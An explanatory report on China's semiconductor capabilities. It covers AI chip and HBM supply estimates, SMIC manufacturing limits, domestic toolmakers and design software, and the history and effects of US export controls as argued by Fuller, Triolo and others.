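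The gap is wider in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies connected to a processor by thousands of tiny wires. AI chips need it because they spend much of their time moving data. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the frontier and estimates that CXMT and XMC, a Wuhan manufacturer, can supply enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips in 2026.

Huawei has designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by making two versions of its latest AI chip, the Ascend 950. One handles the stage of running an AI model that needs less data traffic, and it probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can supply in volume. Huawei saves its HBM for the other.

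Epoch AI projects that Huawei will partly catch up with Nvidia in its supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese production grows. Nvidia would have 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

### How many AI chips China can make

Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, and they report that Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million. Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. These claims about China's AI chips can both be right, because the first is about the number of dies and the second is about Huawei's position relative to Nvidia.

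Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese firms bought about 90 suitable DUV machines in 2024, each able to make up to 2.4 million wafer passes a year. Since each wafer needs many passes, they conclude that these machines could support several million wafers a year. This is an upper limit based on only one type of equipment. SemiAnalysis forecasts 60,000 wafers a month, or only 720,000 a year. Even that could yield millions of dies, but each Ascend 950 contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips.

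Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, some of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much.

McGuire got a similar result earlier with different assumptions. He calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. He expected Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 17.5.

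These ratios depend on the measure. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak computing speed of an Ascend 950, but only twice the memory bandwidth of the version with HBM. If that version costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters more than peak speed for some AI work. But Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of its chips' peak speed. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for Huawei's total output to be comparable to Nvidia's.

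AI chips are particularly hard for SMIC to supply because they are large. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and yield falls roughly exponentially with area. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would have no defect, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies. Those are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's previous AI chip and the Ascend 950, respectively. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies for this reason.

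American rules stop Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made abroad, so most of them depend on SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main bottleneck for Huawei. Both could be true if Huawei, as SMIC's main customer, gets production slots that smaller firms can't.

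More factories may eventually help. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huahong on government orders. Even with the license, Huahong would probably have to raise its yields through its own experience.

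## Why equipment, materials and design software lag, and what export controls changed

SMIC's most advanced factory is full of American, Dutch and Japanese machines. In 2021, Fuller named fabrication equipment and design software as areas of great weakness for China, and he told Kuo much the same in October 2023. He attributes this partly to Beijing's early neglect of suppliers in these fields, but he also thinks the technology is hard to master even with plenty of money.

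### Why money isn't enough

In *Export Controls Effectively Constrain China’s Advance in Microchip Production* (2023), a brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies, Fuller argues that toolmakers learn much of their trade from their customers. A chipmaker working on a new process tests its suppliers' machines in production, and the suppliers learn which changes improve the yield. Chinese toolmakers, he says, are too small and too far behind to work closely with TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and political tension will probably keep them out. They can work with SMIC, although it is itself years behind.

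Chipmakers are also wary of unproven machines. Fuller cites an estimate that Chinese equipment makers would have to promise a yield advantage of 10 percent or more before customers would leave an established supplier. A low price doesn't help much. For example, a hypothetical factory sells $1 billion of chips a year at an 80 percent yield and saves $20 million by buying cheaper machines for one production step. If those machines lower its yield by one percentage point, it loses $12.5 million of sales a year, which wipes out the saving in less than two years.

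China has overcome a similar embargo before, building a satellite industry after the United States stopped selling it satellite technology. Fuller argues that satellites were an easier case because other countries were still willing to help and the work suited large state-owned organisations that do most things in-house. The technology for chipmaking machines is concentrated in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and all three restrict its export. Leading toolmakers that have lost ground have usually lost it to other established firms.

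The figures from before the controls fit this account. Chinese toolmakers received only 5 to 10 percent of what China spent on chip equipment in 2018. Most of their machines went to solar panel makers, flat screen makers and chip packaging plants. In 2021 Chinese toolmakers had less than 3 percent of the world market.

### The four main kinds of machine

China is furthest behind in lithography. ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine and 90 percent of immersion DUV machines (which have water under the lens), according to the American Enterprise Institute. China's best-known lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was supposed to finish a machine for 28-nanometre chips in late 2022. After years of hype, Fuller was rightly sceptical in 2023. SMIC received the first machine only in the summer of 2025, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American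 Affairs article by Paul Triolo, an analyst who has also written with Fuller.

By early 2026 SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company half owned by SiCarrier. Triolo tentatively assumes that Chinese immersion machines will enter mass production in mid-to-late 2027, if they prove reliable.

EUV is much harder. ASML's machine produces EUV light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine needs a vacuum and extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. Triolo cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that a Chinese prototype could generate this light, though industry observers had seen no independent proof. Even with a working light source, engineers would still have to keep tin off the mirrors and hold everything in alignment at production speed.

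Triolo sketches a best case in which Huawei's network of firms makes small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027, but calls it speculative. In the scenario he considers most consistent with Huawei's current plans, EUV isn't ready for production by 2030.

Chinese firms have done better in deposition. Their share of Chinese foundries' deposition equipment purchases rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Fuller told Kuo that most of the gains were in older processes and non-critical steps. He saw little progress in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. He expected the growth in demand to favour foreign suppliers, because advanced chips need more deposition than older ones and most factories that make advanced chips are outside China.

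Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching. In 2023 Fuller described AMEC, one of the two leading Chinese firms, as selling machines for non-critical and some semi-critical steps at 28 nanometres, but only for non-critical steps at 5 nanometres. By the end of 2024, however, AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers installed, according to American Affairs, and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT were using its machines in volume. This work is important because flash memory requires deep, narrow holes through a tall stack of layers. AMEC also advertises machines for logic chips at "5 nm and beyond", but this is weaker evidence because it comes from the company's own publicity.

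Process control means inspecting and measuring wafers during production. Almost all of this equipment is critical, because a factory has to find its faults to raise its yield. Established suppliers also learn from the data their installed machines collect, which newcomers don't have. In 2023 Fuller found Chinese firms largely confined to simple jobs such as checking blank wafers. Triolo writes that Chinese measuring tools now work well with multi-patterning, but he gives no sales or performance figures.

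In September 2023, Fuller cited a survey by the bank UBS in which 70 percent of respondents considered local equipment worse in stability, precision and reliability. While 97 percent expected Chinese firms to achieve a market breakthrough in non-critical equipment within three years, only 3 percent expected one in critical equipment.

That period ended in 2026. The 97 percent were probably right. The pessimism about critical equipment still looks right for lithography but too strong for etching, at least in memory factories.

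### Materials

Fuller wrote little about materials in his 2021 and 2023 pieces, mentioning them mostly alongside equipment as something the Big Fund and later tax policy supported. Triolo gives them more weight. In *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (American Affairs, 2024), he points out that extending deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography to 7 nanometres takes suitable photoresists as well as good machines. A photoresist is a light-sensitive coating that records the circuit pattern on the wafer.

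EUV makes the coating even more important. Each particle of EUV light carries about 14 times as much energy as a particle of DUV light, so the same dose contains far fewer particles. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root. If a tiny spot receives 100 particles of EUV light instead of 1,400 particles of DUV light, the variation rises from about 3 percent to 10 percent, and some features will print badly even on a perfect machine. Chemists can make the coating more sensitive or help it print finer or smoother lines, but improving one of these properties usually makes another worse.

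The factory also needs masks, the plates that carry the pattern. Intel-owned IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare are the leading suppliers of the machines that write EUV masks. Triolo found no public sign of a comparable Chinese supplier. The Chinese mask maker Qingyi still described its 28-nanometre masks as under development.

China is much stronger in raw materials. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, puts China's share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90 percent. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers also comes from China. This gives Beijing bargaining power, though it doesn't help Chinese firms make better photoresist.

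### Design software

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics) dominate design software, with about 73 percent of the world market in 2018. When a foundry develops a new process, it works with them early to make sure that finished designs will be manufactured correctly. By the time the process is open to other customers, the three companies' software already supports it.

Fuller told Kuo that foundries are unlikely to invite a vendor into this work unless it already covers the whole design sequence and operates near the frontier. Chinese vendors met neither condition. New firms elsewhere have the same difficulty because they can usually afford to develop only one good tool, and the big three often buy the firms that succeed.

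Chinese vendors sold $77 million of design software in 2019, about 10 percent of the Chinese market. The strongest, Huada Empyrean, had tools for the whole design process only for some analog chips, which process continuous signals such as sound. The Big Fund later invested twenty times as much in another vendor, Gigada, as it had in Huada. Even so, Triolo reports in American Affairs that advanced Chinese chip designers were still using Western software in early 2026, and that local vendors had made only limited progress at mature nodes.

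China's dependence on foreign design software hurts it less than its dependence on foreign machines, because software is easy to copy and hard to trace. A foreign vendor's representative told Fuller in 2020 that at least one company on the Entity List had set up a shell company to hold its licences. Triolo thinks HiSilicon now gets source code and upgrades through a secondary market.

The US government has also been willing to lift these controls in exchange for concessions. Electronics360 reports that in early July 2025 it lifted restrictions on design software, and in return China eased its export controls on materials such as gallium and germanium.

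### How the controls grew

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | US puts Huawei on the Entity List | Huawei loses American software but can still buy many chips made abroad |
| August 2020 | US tightens the Huawei rules | Foreign factories need a licence to make Huawei's chips on American machines |
| December 2020 | US adds SMIC to the Entity List | Restrictions focus on 10 nanometres and below |
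| October 2022 | US restricts tools, parts and staff | Controls reach advanced factories and toolmakers across China |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands add controls, and the US tightens its own | Restrictions reach more foreign tools, including some older ASML machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands widens its controls | More immersion DUV and inspection machines need licences |
| December 2024 | US restricts software for adapting DUV machines | Multi-patterning becomes somewhat harder |
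| July 2025 | US lifts its restrictions on design software | Sales resume under a deal over materials |

Several of these measures closed gaps in earlier ones. The 2019 rules restricted hardware made in the United States but not American firms' hardware made elsewhere. Qualcomm, for example, could design a chip in California, pay TSMC to make it in Taiwan and legally sell it to Huawei. The August 2020 rule closed this gap by covering chips made with American equipment. Almost every advanced factory uses such equipment, so Washington could now restrict what a Taiwanese foundry made for a Chinese customer.

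The October 2022 rules went well beyond Huawei. They restricted logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, advanced memory, and parts for Chinese toolmakers. American toolmakers had to withdraw their American staff from the affected factories. The US government acted without its allies at first. Japan and the Netherlands had wanted a limit of 10 nanometres or below and reached an informal understanding with Washington only in January 2023.

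The delay gave China time to stockpile. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of immersion DUV machines in 2024. Members of Congress have since introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale and servicing of such machines in China.

The direction of policy was still uncertain in December 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls on chips and computing power more strictly. Rhodium considers a course between the two more likely.

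### What Fuller expected and advised

In March 2021 Fuller expected President Biden to leave the controls roughly as they were or loosen them. He pointed to Biden's choice for commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had criticised the decision to list Huawei. The October 2022 rules proved this forecast wrong.

The reasoning behind it has held up better. Fuller argued that controls aimed mainly at Huawei gave other companies little reason to help China replace American technology, because they could sell to Huawei's competitors instead. Wide controls, he argued, would give Chinese and foreign firms a common interest in finding substitutes. In May 2020 the head of KLA, an American toolmaker, had already told investors the company would consider moving more production to Southeast Asia to escape the rules. By Fuller's argument, the much wider controls of 2022 should have sped up the search for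 alternatives.

By September 2023, Fuller considered the controls effective. In his DIIS brief, he sets a modest standard for success, which is to make advanced chipmaking in China more expensive rather than to prevent it. SMIC's extra lithography steps and low yields are good evidence that the controls have done this.

Fuller overestimated how tight the export controls were. He wrote that SMIC could no longer get advanced DUV machines or have its equipment serviced for processes of 16 nanometres and below. Chinese firms kept buying immersion DUV machines in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres report that ASML still often services them in China.

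He also expected China to become a less important customer. Its share of the world's chip equipment purchases peaked at 22 to 25 percent in 2022, and he cited a forecast of 20 percent for 2023. Yet ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chip equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, although total chip investment fell slightly. Some of this buying was probably a response to the controls, since a factory that expects to lose its supplier has good reason to order early.

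Fuller advised the United States and its allies to keep their controls and subsidies but not to extend the controls to mature nodes. He called such an extension "excessively punitive mission creep" and thought China would fail to catch up even without it.

This line is hard to draw because the same immersion machine can make 28-nanometre chips for cars or, with several exposures, 7-nanometre chips for AI. Banning its sale restricts mature production too, but a government that allows sales for mature chips has to trust the buyer or monitor the factory. Fedasiuk and Torres would regulate machines by what they can do, refuse most exports of advanced lithography to anywhere in China, and cut off servicing. They say older machines unsuited to advanced chips could still be sold, but their plan would probably affect mature factories more than Fuller wanted.

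### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Triolo argues in American Affairs that American policy solved the Chinese toolmakers' biggest problem, finding customers. Before the October 2022 export controls, Chinese chipmakers preferred the best foreign machines and had little reason to risk their yields on local ones. The controls forced YMTC, CXMT and SMIC to try tools from AMEC and Naura, which gained production experience they could otherwise have spent years seeking. He concludes that "the era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment has arrived.

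He expects that by 2028 new factories in China will be able to run with half of their machines made domestically, even without state support. Triolo reports that unwritten official guidance from late 2025 calls for new factories to buy at least 50 percent of their machines from Chinese firms, and that the authorities typically reject plans that fall short. The guidance applies mainly to older processes, and advanced factories get considerable leeway because there may not be enough suitable Chinese machines. The quota also makes market share a poorer measure of quality, since a factory may buy a Chinese machine just to get its permit.

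Much of Triolo's evidence comes from industry insiders he doesn't name, and some of it is hard to reconcile with the rest. For example, he writes that YMTC already has a fully domestic production line for advanced flash memory, which doesn't fit easily with his account of Chinese lithography unless "fully domestic" excludes the lithography machines.

TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* bases its September 2026 claim that controls had removed Chinese bottlenecks on narrower evidence, Morgan Stanley data reported by the *South China Morning Post*. The data cover 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings targeted a technology for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 had close ties to the chip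 supply chain. The figures show that more of these companies are raising money, but a company can list long before its machines are good enough for SMIC to rely on.

Trade figures have similar limits. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, cites a European Commission study to argue that suppliers elsewhere replaced American ones. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent, while China's share of the global industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. Most of that period came before the October 2022 rules, and a larger market share is evidence of growth but does not show that China's technology improved.

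Export controls probably sped up Chinese toolmaking. In 2018, when buyers could choose freely, Chinese firms still had no more than a tenth of domestic spending on chip equipment. Once foreign supply looked unreliable, their share of deposition tool sales nearly tripled in about two years. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to electric cars and solar panels, where strong Chinese competitors emerged without export controls to protect them. Chinese toolmakers might also have risen without the controls, but chip equipment is a harder market to enter.

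Export controls also slowed Chinese chipmaking. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but the Dutch government held up delivery at Washington's request, and the machine never arrived. With EUV, SMIC could have avoided many of the repeated exposures that now raise its costs. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, which fits both effects.

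Fuller and Triolo disagree most sharply about whether experience with easier chips carries over to harder ones. Fuller wrote in 2023 that a huge expansion at mature nodes wouldn't do much to prepare Chinese toolmakers for advanced ones. Triolo expects skills from memory factories to spread to advanced logic at an increasing pace. AMEC's progress in etching partly supports his view, but TSMC reportedly stopped using Chinese tools in its 2-nanometre factories in 2025, so Chinese firms still can't learn at the leading edge. They have barely begun to learn from volume production in lithography.
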